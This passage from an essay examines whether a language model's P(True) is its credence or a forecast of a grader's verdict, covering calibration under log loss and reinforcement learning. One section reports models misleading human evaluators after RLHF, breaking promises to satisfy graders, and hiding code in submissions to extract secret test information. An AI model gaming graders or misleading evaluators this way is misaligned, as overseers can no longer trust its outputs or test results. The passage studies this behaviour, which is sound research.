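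In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested such sentences on 12 models, including some from the Qwen, Gemma and K2 families and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They picked 200 simple claims by hand from a language model's suggestions, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". The models judged whether a speaker called Robin made sense. Except for Haiku when it reasoned before answering, they ranked the sentences as people do, with "but I don't believe that" between the ordinary sentence and the contradiction. Paraphrases made little difference. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of the "but I don't believe that" sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, far more than for the control sentences.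 So the models distinguish between asserting a sentence and merely reading it aloud.

The researchers then described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence and her beliefs. The models rated how likely she was to say each of four things. In one situation, Robin had looked and the claim appeared true, but a feeling made her believe the opposite. Most models rated her as likely to assert her belief despite her evidence. But when asked which situation a speaker of the odd sentence might be in, models often chose situations in which they had rated her as unlikely to say it. With reasoning switched on, this happened in 27% to 58% of the situations where the speaker ratings had excluded the sentence, depending on the model family.

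Zheng and colleagues also examined 1,741 written reasoning traces. When the sentence came without context, the models rejected it in about 70% of the traces by citing Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. No trace contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could assert. The traces need not reflect how the models actually reached their ratings, as the researchers note, but they are consistent with the mismatch in those ratings. The models seem to have learned from philosophy and linguistics texts that assertion implies belief, and to apply this as a fact about sentences.

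These findings all concern Robin. A model can know that people vouch for what they assert without vouching for anything when it gives "True" a high probability, just as an actor can know what a promise is and say "I promise" on stage without promising anything. The study removes one possible obstacle to the credence reading, that models might not know what assertion involves. Evidence that a model stands behind its own "True" has to come from its later behavior.

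### One belief behind many answers

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests of whether a model's stated probability guides its choices, as a credence must. They gave models patient descriptions from four medical settings and asked for the probability of a diagnosis. They asked for a decision in a separate conversation so that the first answer couldn't influence the second.

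The main test checks whether the stated probability contains all the information about the patient that affects the decision. Suppose a model gives two hundred patients the same 30% chance of a disease and recommends treatment for half of them. If the treated half turn out to have the disease more often, the model had information that the 30% left out. The other test checks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Neither test requires the researcher to know what the model wants, which helps because it is hard to justify assuming that a model prefers more points or more money. The stated probabilities did leave out some information that affected decisions, though only a little for the strongest models.

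In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September 2026, the economist Alex Smolin and the machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder took a broader approach. They treated belief as a hidden quantity and every answer as a noisy measurement of it, so that no single wording has to be the right one. They used nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and three domains with 500 cases each:

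- In the medical domain, the model decides whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, using survey data on age, blood pressure, smoking and so on.
- In the social domain, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and judges whether a certain player is one.
- In the scientific domain, it reads the materials of a survey experiment and predicts which of two conditions produced the higher average response.

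For every case, the researchers collected 16 outputs. Three were assessments of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening. Four told the model to act if the probability was above some threshold, four described a bet, and four stated how much worse one kind of error was than the other. Smolin and Wilder matched the last three types. A bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking if

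4z − (1 − z) > 0, so z > 0.20

where z is the probability of disease. A model that maximises its expected points should therefore accept this bet in just those cases where it screens at a 20% threshold, and where it screens if a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test. The other thresholds were 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

The statistical model gives each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1, and lets the probability of choosing "yes" in decision j rise with it:

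logit Pr(yes to j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j above zero

Here logit(z) is log(z / (1 − z)), and α_j and β_j set how readily and how sharply the answer to question j turns to "yes". After fitting these on some cases, the researchers estimated z for new cases from one group of answers and predicted the other answers. For capable models, the predictions ordered two cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much worse for weak models. For the most capable models, predictions also stayed accurate for types of question and even domains not used in the fitting. A version with two hidden numbers per case predicted no better than the version with one.

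How much of this could a single stated probability have supplied? To find out, Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the numerical answer alone and compared the results:

share recovered = (c_stated − 0.5) / (c_all − 0.5)

where c is the proportion of pairs in the right order. If all the other answers together gave 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. This is the share that exceeded 90% for the best models. The strongest model also came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, whereas weaker ones often wanted a higher probability before they would accept a bet than before they would take an equivalent decision.

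For capable models, this is good evidence of something belief-like. A single number for each case links the model's stated probability, rating, screening decision and bet, roughly as a credence should under decision theory. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a stated probability is just a piece of text unconnected to the rest of the model's behaviour.

The result applies less directly to P(True), because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while P(True) is usually measured immediately, without any reasoning. Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs developed during reasoning. They had two models reason about 30 cases per domain, with five separate chains of reasoning per case and five answers after each chain. Which chain the model had followed accounted for about half of the variation in its answers to a case. A P(True) measured without reasoning might therefore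 reflect a view that the model would abandon after a few sentences of thought.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested a measure closer to a raw token probability. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of the chosen answer, then asked the same questions again with the option to abstain. Lower confidence in the first round predicted abstaining in the second. They also altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). Shifting these in a direction associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and shifting them the opposite way made it abstain more. This shows cause as well as correlation, but the direction may partly represent the inclination to abstain, because they found it by comparing questions where the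 model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions where it barely did.

### A payoff that separates the fact from the verdict

None of these findings excludes the verdict reading. The bets that Smolin and Wilder offered pay if the patient has kidney disease, whatever anyone's opinion, but nothing in the 1,500 cases gave the model a reason to expect a competent judge to be wrong about that. If a model's hidden number were its estimate of what a well-informed doctor would conclude, it would produce the same bets, ratings and screening decisions. The second hidden number had nothing to explain, because no prompt asked about a grader. The abstention experiment doesn't exclude the verdict reading either, because it instructed the models to abstain "to avoid making an error", and a model can avoid errors by forecasting the answer key.

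The credence reading is still the simpler explanation of these results. A model deciding whether to bet on a claim about a patient's kidneys has no obvious use for a grader's opinion, so a defender of the verdict reading has to explain why a forecast of that opinion would guide the bet. The model may be imitating an informed adviser throughout, including when it bets. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the results show belief.

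A choice whose payoff depends on whether the statement is true would separate the two readings if the model knows that the grader errs in that case. Such payoffs are easy to build. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), each choice is set by a single threshold p*. The model can pay a stake of 100 for a reward of 100 / p* if the event happens, so at a threshold of 0.5 it risks 100 to receive 200. A model that maximizes the expected amount accepts when its probability for the event is above p*. The model states its belief in a separate conversation that contains the evidence but no actions or payoffs.

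The test could use the statement "This goldfish remembered the feeding hour for a month." The prompt describes an electronic log showing that the fish found the feeding lever at the right hour after a month away from it. It also says that a panel of labellers has not seen the log and has wrongly marked nine out of ten similar statements false. The model receives three separate questions, each with this same background. The first asks whether the statement is true. The second is a fact bet, which pays if the fish did remember, and the third is a verdict bet, which pays the same amount if the panel marks the statement true.

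Suppose the model's credence is 0.9 and it expects a 0.1 chance that the panel will mark the statement true. At a threshold of 0.5, the fact bet has an expected gain of 0.9 × 200 − 100 = 80, and the verdict bet an expected loss of 80. By varying the threshold, a researcher can find the point at which the model stops accepting each bet, and so the probability that the bet implies. Comparing these with P(True) gives four main outcomes:

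| Fact bet implies | Verdict bet implies | P(True) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | P(True) follows the model's credence |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The model has a credence, but P(True) forecasts the panel |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The model distrusts the log, or uses the forecast for everything |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The model ignored the panel's errors, so the trial decides nothing |

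The test would need hundreds of statements, since one would prove little, and the panel should wrongly mark some of them true. It would also need to use real misconceptions, which the kind of rater who judged the model's answers in training commonly gets wrong. Otherwise, if P(True) followed the fact, a defender of the verdict reading could say that it predicts the verdicts of those raters rather than the panel's. The model would also need enough evidence to judge these statements correctly.

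Two practical problems remain. Yamin and colleagues note that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation, and points in a prompt may mean nothing to it. Using identical payoffs for both bets helps, since indifference or caution should affect them about equally. The second problem is that somebody normally settles a bet. A model might read "pays if the fish remembered" as "pays if the experimenter decides that the fish remembered", which would make the fact bet another verdict bet. A lever log that triggers the payment automatically reduces this risk. A task whose outcome depends on the fact itself, such as a program that fails if the model relied on a false claim, would reduce it further.

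## What each stage of training rewards

Training adjusts a model to do well against a label or score that somebody supplied, whereas a bet on a goldfish's memory can be settled by what the fish did. It therefore helps to work out which value of P(True) does best at each stage of training.

### The minimum of log loss

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use log loss (cross-entropy). The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

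Suppose the training data contain the same truth query many times, followed by "True" in a share v of the cases and by "False" in the rest. Writing q for P(True), and ignoring all other replies, the average loss is

L(q) = −v log q − (1 − v) log(1 − q)

and its slope is

L′(q) = −v/q + (1 − v)/(1 − q)

The slope is zero when v(1 − q) = (1 − v)q, which simplifies to q = v. It is negative below that point and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when P(True) equals the probability of the label "True" given the prompt.

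For example, suppose annotators marked the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory as true in 70 of 100 cases. The average loss is 0.61 if the model's probability q is 0.7, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 0.76 if it is 0.9. A model that gave the myth a probability of only 0.05, because its other training text contained good evidence about goldfish, would have a loss of 2.11. Further training on these labels would move its probability away from the better-supported 0.05 and towards 0.7, the rate at which annotators marked the myth true.

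A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) lists log loss and the Brier score as examples. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) states that, for a whole vocabulary, average log loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the data and the model, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in the data.

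### What the label is

In pretraining, the label is the token that came next in some document. For a truth query, that means whatever followed similar wording in old quizzes, worksheets and forum posts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that fitting the distribution of text leads a model to generate false statements even if every training document is accurate. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also argue that pretraining leaves a model roughly calibrated in a limited sense: the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability should have a total probability under the model close to their total share of the training distribution. This kind of calibration measures agreement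 with the training text, so it would hold just as well for a model trained on a collection of popular myths.

In supervised fine-tuning, the label is an answer that an annotator wrote following instructions they were given. Training therefore rewards the model most when P(True) equals the probability that such an annotator would write "True" after the prompt.

Developers can also take labels from an answer key. Kadavath and colleagues did this when they trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. They collected 30 answers per question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training data. The log loss on these copies is lowest when the model predicts 20/30, or about 0.67, which is the fraction of answers that the marking procedure accepted.

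Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with log loss on seven benchmarks, including yes-or-no questions about whether its own answers were correct. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, fell from 0.163 to 0.034. The derivation implies such a drop for a model that learns how often the benchmarks accept answers of each kind.

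If a grader supplied the training labels, a P(True) that is optimal on the training distribution is by definition a prediction of the grader's verdict. After pretraining alone, it is a prediction of text.

### Why reinforcement learning pushes P(True) to the ends

In reinforcement learning, the score usually depends only on the sampled answer, so "True" receives the same score whether the model gave it a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

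Suppose that the answer to a truth query earns a reward of 1 if the grader agrees with it and 0 otherwise. The model says "True" with probability q, and the grader's verdict is "true" with probability v. The expected reward is

R(q) = vq + (1 − v)(1 − q) = (1 − v) + (2v − 1)q

This expected reward is linear in q, so it is highest at one end. If v is above 0.5, the best q is 1, and if v is below 0.5, the best q is 0. With v = 0.7, a model that answers "True" 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, while one that always answers "True" gets 0.70. The best q is the same for v = 0.51 as for v = 0.99. After this training, P(True) still shows which verdict is more likely, but it is no longer a forecast of the verdict, and it isn't a credence in the statement either.

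The same logic applies to open-ended answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), on training models to give distributions of answers, notes that maximising expected reward can produce models that put most of their probability on a single output. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that tokens whose updates narrow the distribution consistently outweigh those whose updates widen it. Grading that gives "I don't know" a zero also encourages guessing, because a guess has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing in an exam. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

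### The temperature of 2.5

Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed their RLHF model's miscalibration on all three evaluations they tried by setting its temperature to 2.5. With two possible answers, this divides logit(q) by 2.5, so a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86. The miscalibration didn't surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. They also cite an earlier result on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a plain language model at a lower temperature.

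One might expect the derivation above to rule out such an easy repair, since nothing can be recovered from a P(True) of exactly 1. But developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from that model, the best q satisfies

logit(q) = logit(q₀) + (2v − 1)/β

where q₀ is P(True) before reinforcement learning. The table shows what happens if q₀ was a perfect forecast, equal to v, and β is 1/3.

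| Chance that the grader marks the statement true | P(True) after reinforcement learning | The same at a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

In this idealised case, training stretches the probabilities by about the same factor, and one temperature undoes most of the stretching. Without a penalty, the optimum is 1 in all three rows, so no temperature can recover the differences. The example only illustrates a possible mechanism, because RLHF mostly rewards conversational replies and seldom involves truth queries. But it fits Kadavath and colleagues' warning that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

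### Calibration after heavier reinforcement learning

Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training, and later studies mostly find poor calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and RLHF make a base model's calibration worse even when accuracy improves. It also cites a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This is some evidence against the verdict reading, because a grader using an answer key would give both the same mark.

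Xie and colleagues found a pattern close to the two-valued optimum in five open models. Confidence dropped towards 0 where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly 1 above some level of accuracy. They also let Qwen3-4B look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence in its answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidences lay in between. In the version fine-tuned with log loss, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

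But when they gave Qwen3-4B more reinforcement learning, its calibration error fell slightly, from 0.163 to 0.135. They attribute the drop to higher accuracy, which brought the model's average accuracy closer to its inflated confidence. The model became no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen3's developers had already used GRPO, the method in the experiment, in the last stage of its training. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the others.

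A higher temperature can correct the scale of the probabilities, but it can't restore information that training has destroyed. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports some loss of this kind. Before GRPO, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Afterwards, both kinds of response had higher probabilities than before, and the gap between them was smaller.

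The effect can also depend on when one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems by different methods, and measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. Before any reasoning, the reinforcement-learning version tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail. Its confidence was higher on a randomly chosen solved problem than on a randomly chosen failed one only 32% of the time, compared with 59% for the original model. After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of any version's. Keeping only the most confident tenth of its solutions and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered accuracy for the version trained on worked solutions. Researchers usually measure P(True) before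 any reasoning, when this model's confidence was least reliable, although P(True) is a different measure from the concentration of next-token probabilities.

### Rewarding a stated probability

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to ruin calibration if the reward depends on a probability that the model states. Damani and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that had the model write an answer and a confidence s, and then paid

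reward = c − (s − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer has a chance v of being marked correct, the expected penalty is v(1 − s)² + (1 − v)s², which is smallest at s = v.

After ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several paragraphs, a 7-billion-parameter base model got 37% of its answers wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. On six other question sets, 46% of its answers were wrong and the error was 0.46. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. One would expect these figures from a model that always claims to be certain. With the new reward, the calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other sets. However, a HotpotQA answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a stored string, so the reward restored a forecast of whether the answer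 would match the key.

Calibration also depends on the training algorithm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a certain gene would strongly affect some feature of a cell, and rewarded it by the log-likelihood of the outcome. PPO and RLOO gave calibration errors of about 0.04, while GRPO gave 0.29. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence as the model becomes more confident. Removing this step reduced its error to 0.04. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models can also exploit a badly designed confidence reward, lowering their accuracy on harder questions.

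The labels in the gene experiment came from laboratory measurements rather than anyone's opinion, so predicting a label was close to predicting what happened in the cells. Similarly, if a model were trained on records of goldfish pressing levers, the optimal probability would be a forecast of what the fish did, apart from faults in the levers.

### How far the derivation goes

The log-loss result shows which output is best for prompts that the training data cover, but not how the model computes it. A model could estimate how long goldfish remember and then correct for the annotators' habits, or it could learn only the habits. If both methods gave the same probabilities, they would have the same loss, so we can't tell from the loss whether any state inside the model is an estimate of what is true.

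The assumption that a prompt appears many times is also unrealistic, because most statements appear in training as a truth query at most once. If a prompt appeared once with the label "False", the loss on that example alone would be lowest at q = 0. A model gives intermediate values because it uses the same parameters for many prompts and so treats similar statements alike. Its P(True) for a new statement is an extrapolation, and more than one way of extrapolating can fit the same labels.

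The best forecast of a reliable grader's verdict is also a good estimate of the truth, and a model can hardly predict which answers a chemistry key will mark correct on new questions without knowing some chemistry. Scattered misprints in the key change little, because the model can't predict where they are. But if graders share a misconception, the model can learn it from the labels like any other regularity. The derivation therefore supports the verdict reading most strongly for topics on which graders repeatedly make the same mistake.

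### Persuading raters and reasoning about the score

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model better at winning approval without making it more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied question answering and programming, and concluded that an imperfect training reward led models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. In a further experiment, they rewarded a model only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model's explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators chose "unsure".

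In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for models that act on their beliefs about a grader. They faced much the same difficulty as researchers who study P(True). A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, they fine-tuned two copies of each model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

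They tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late snapshot's rate before it had seen any documents was close to 87%, so most of the gap between its two rates came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

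Developers and evaluators have also reported models reasoning about scores without any such documents. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a March post on OpenAI's alignment site, describes how reasoning about rewards, grading and oversight increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models. Højmark and colleagues give a hand-picked example in which a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw data showing that a grader rewarded even ones and decided to satisfy the grader. They also summarise reports from other organisations. Anthropic found that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. METR,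 an independent evaluator of AI models, saw GPT-5.6 Sol hide code in its interim submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Højmark and Newman reported that an open-weight model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how training on its outputs would change its later behaviour. Their best guess is that this developed from reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

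This may do limited harm. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a sceptical reply to the OpenAI post, quotes the post as saying that such reasoning is broadly useful and not harmful in itself, and that successful cheating on rewards remained very rare in the training studied.

These findings show that some models can represent a grader and act on what they expect it to reward, but not that models do this when they answer a truth query. Most of the evidence comes from coding tasks, where the model can often see tests and scoring files. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they measured. A truth query usually mentions no grader and leaves no room for written reasoning.

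Their method could be adapted to truth queries. A researcher could give two copies of a model the same evidence about goldfish but opposite documents about how graders mark claims about goldfish, and then compare P(True). The documents would have to be designed carefully, because a model that learns that graders accept a claim has some reason to think the claim is true. A change in P(True) could then be an ordinary change of credence. Models made a similar inference in early trials, where they tended to assume that other parties shared a preference when the documents described only one party's preferences.

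## When credence and predicted verdict differ, in numbers

Training on a grader's labels draws P(True) towards the rate at which the grader marks similar statements true. The distance between that rate and the model's credence depends on how the grader treats the particular statement. Three probabilities, all of them the model's own estimates, are enough to calculate it:

- c is the credence that the statement is true.
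- s is the chance that the grader marks the statement true if it is true.
- f is the chance that the grader marks the statement true if it is false.

The grader can arrive at "true" because the statement is true and the grader recognises it, which has a probability of s·c. Or the statement is false and the grader accepts it anyway, which has a probability of f·(1 − c). These cannot both happen, so the two probabilities add up to the predicted verdict v:

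v = s·c + f·(1 − c)

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.05 in the myth that goldfish remember for only three seconds. It expects the graders to mark the myth true with a probability of 0.95 if it is true and, because many of them believe it, 0.60 if it is false. Then

v = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.0475 + 0.57 ≈ 0.62

For a statement that graders can easily check, s might be 0.97 and f 0.03. With the same credence of 0.05, the predicted verdict is 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 0.08. P(True) would be 0.05 for both statements on the credence reading, but on the verdict reading it would be 0.62 for the earlier statement and 0.08 for this one.

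The formula also has the form v = f + (s − f)·c, a straight line that runs from f to s as the credence goes from 0 to 1:

| Credence | Predicted verdict, ordinary statement | Predicted verdict, myth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

For the myth, the forecast stays between 0.60 and 0.95 whatever the model's credence. A P(True) of 0.05 would therefore be strong evidence that the model was not forecasting these graders' verdicts, though it could still be forecasting those of fish biologists, whose f might be 0.01. The predicted verdict can also be lower than the credence. If graders often reject the true claim that goldfish remember for months, with s at 0.40 and f at 0.05, a credence of 0.95 gives a predicted verdict of 0.38.

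### Working back from the verdict to the credence

A researcher who knew that P(True) was a forecast of these graders could solve the formula for c:

c = (v − f) / (s − f)

With the unrounded forecast of 0.6175, this gives 0.0175 / 0.35 = 0.05, the real credence. The researcher has to estimate f, though, perhaps from a survey of raters. If she estimates 0.55 instead of 0.60, she gets 0.0675 / 0.40, or about 0.17, more than three times the real credence. If she estimates 0.65, she gets about −0.11, which can't be a probability.

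Calculating the credence from v means dividing by s − f, which multiplies any error in v by 1 / (s − f). That factor is 2.9 for the myth and 1.06 for the ordinary statement. If s and f are equal, the verdict doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, and the credence can't be recovered from v. So the inversion works badly for misconceptions that graders share, though it works well when the credence and predicted verdict hardly differ.

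*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a similar inversion for groups of predictions. The method assumes that label errors are uniform and estimates a network's true accuracy at each level of confidence from its accuracy against the faulty labels. This requires only the average rate of label errors in each group, which is much easier to estimate than the error in any one label. The average is little help with the goldfish myth, though, because the myth's f is so far from typical.

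### Values of s and f for real graders

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how several automatic graders score right and wrong answers. Two annotators fact-checked 400 answers to trivia questions without seeing the stored reference answers, and a third person settled their disagreements. In the table below, s is the average score a grader gave to answers the annotators found correct, and f is its average score for incorrect ones. The last two columns apply the formula to those averages.

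| Grader | s | f | Verdict predicted at a credence of 0.05 | Verdict predicted at a credence of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a stored answer | 0.179 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 0.847 | 0.395 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| A language model that compares the answer with the stored ones | 0.802 | 0.027 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own grader, which also consults retrieved evidence | 0.918 | 0.073 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

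So a model that is 95% sure of an answer should give it a P(True) of 0.17 if it forecasts exact matching and 0.88 if it forecasts FactForm. The values also change between sets of answers. In an earlier sample, exact matching accepted 67 of 115 correct answers (s is about 0.58) and none of the 26 wrong ones.

When the majority decides, adding labellers makes random errors less likely but makes a mistake that most labellers share more likely. Suppose the labellers judge independently. If each has a 0.03 chance of accepting an ordinary false statement, a panel of three accepts it with probability about 0.003. If each has a 0.60 chance of accepting the goldfish myth, a panel of three accepts it with probability 0.65 and a panel of 25 with probability 0.85. The predicted verdict on the myth then rises from 0.62 for one labeller to about 0.85 for the panel of 25, while the model's credence stays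 at 0.05.

### Why calibration against the grader's labels cannot decide

On a calibration chart scored with the grader's labels, a model that forecasts verdicts perfectly looks perfectly calibrated. For example, the grader marks true 62% of the statements to which the model gives 0.62. If a model instead reports well-calibrated credences, the statements to which it gives credence c are marked true at a rate of s·c + f·(1 − c), where s and f are the rates at which the grader marks true and false statements true. When s is near 1 and f is near 0, the two charts look almost the same. With a less accurate grader, the credences can look miscalibrated, but so can the output of a model that forecasts verdicts poorly. The chart contains only the model's numbers and the grader's labels, so it can't show which kind of model produced it.

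Suppose 6% of the labels in a True/False benchmark are wrong at random, and a model knows every answer. It reports 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one, but its answers match the labels only 94% of the time, so it looks overconfident by six points. A second, equally knowledgeable model allows for the wrong labels and reports 0.94 for true statements and 0.06 for false ones. It looks perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier score (the squared distance from the label) is 0.056, slightly better than the first model's 0.060.

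Feng and colleagues derive an exact expression for how far wrong labels shift such a comparison. Let p and q be two probabilities for the same statement, y its truth value (1 or 0) and g the grader's mark. Expanding the squares gives

[(p − g)² − (q − g)²] − [(p − y)² − (q − y)²] = −2(p − q)(g − y)

Here p is the credence, 0.05, and q is the forecast, 0.62. The myth is false, so y is 0. If the grader marks it true, the right-hand side is −2 × (−0.57) × 1 = 1.14. The credence scores better by 0.38 against the fact, but the forecast scores better by 0.76 against the grader's mark. A wrong label doesn't change the comparison when p and q are equal, and the distortions add up when the errors all favour the same set of numbers.

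Their pilot study found such a reversal in practice. They had two models answer trivia questions and state their confidence, then used exact-match labels to choose a rule for rescaling each model's confidence. On 141 held-out answers, the rescaled confidences had a Brier score 0.239 better than the raw ones when answers were graded by exact matching, but 0.103 worse when they were graded by human annotators. At an acceptance threshold of 0.8, the rules accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. In effect, the rescaling had turned the models' confidence in their answers into a forecast of whether the wording would match the reference answer. On a fresh set of questions, the loss under human labels was only 0.017, with an uncertainty interval that included zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

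Training on wrong labels can have a similar effect. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares classifiers trained on clean and on partly wrong labels. Average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy with clean labels, but 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below it with random errors at rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. A classifier that had learned to predict the faulty labels would be expected to show this pattern. But there was only one run per error rate, and the software also adjusted each classifier's temperature on data that contained the same errors, so the effect of training can't be separated from the effect of that adjustment.

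### Calibration by imitation

Even an answer key without errors doesn't settle whether the model's probability is its own credence or a prediction of the grader's verdict. Keeling and Street cite a remark about imitating a calibrated person from *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). For that paper, Lin, Hilton and Evans chose a test on which imitating people would fail. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7, so a human's levels of confidence would not have suited it.

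Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction items and tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. One of their measures, a form of P(True), was the probability the model gave the word "True" after its own answer, trained with log loss on whether the answer was correct. The average gap between this probability and accuracy was 7.1 percentage points on multiplication and division. It was 38.4 points on questions with several right answers, because the probabilities were far too low. Lin and colleagues suspect overfitting. The model's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on the questions with several right answers.

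The good result on multiplication and division is evidence that the model did not copy human confidence. But a program generated the arithmetic questions and their answers, so s was practically 1, f was practically 0, and v equalled c. The experiment therefore could not distinguish a credence from a prediction of a correct answer key.

### How many labels are wrong

An error rate of 6% is realistic. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Ong and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, contain errors, based on 14 experts' checks of 5,700 questions. That figure includes wrong keys, unclear questions and questions with several correct options. Errors are more common in some subjects, such as virology, where 57% of the checked questions had some fault and about a third had a wrong key. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the virology questions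 but first on those without errors.

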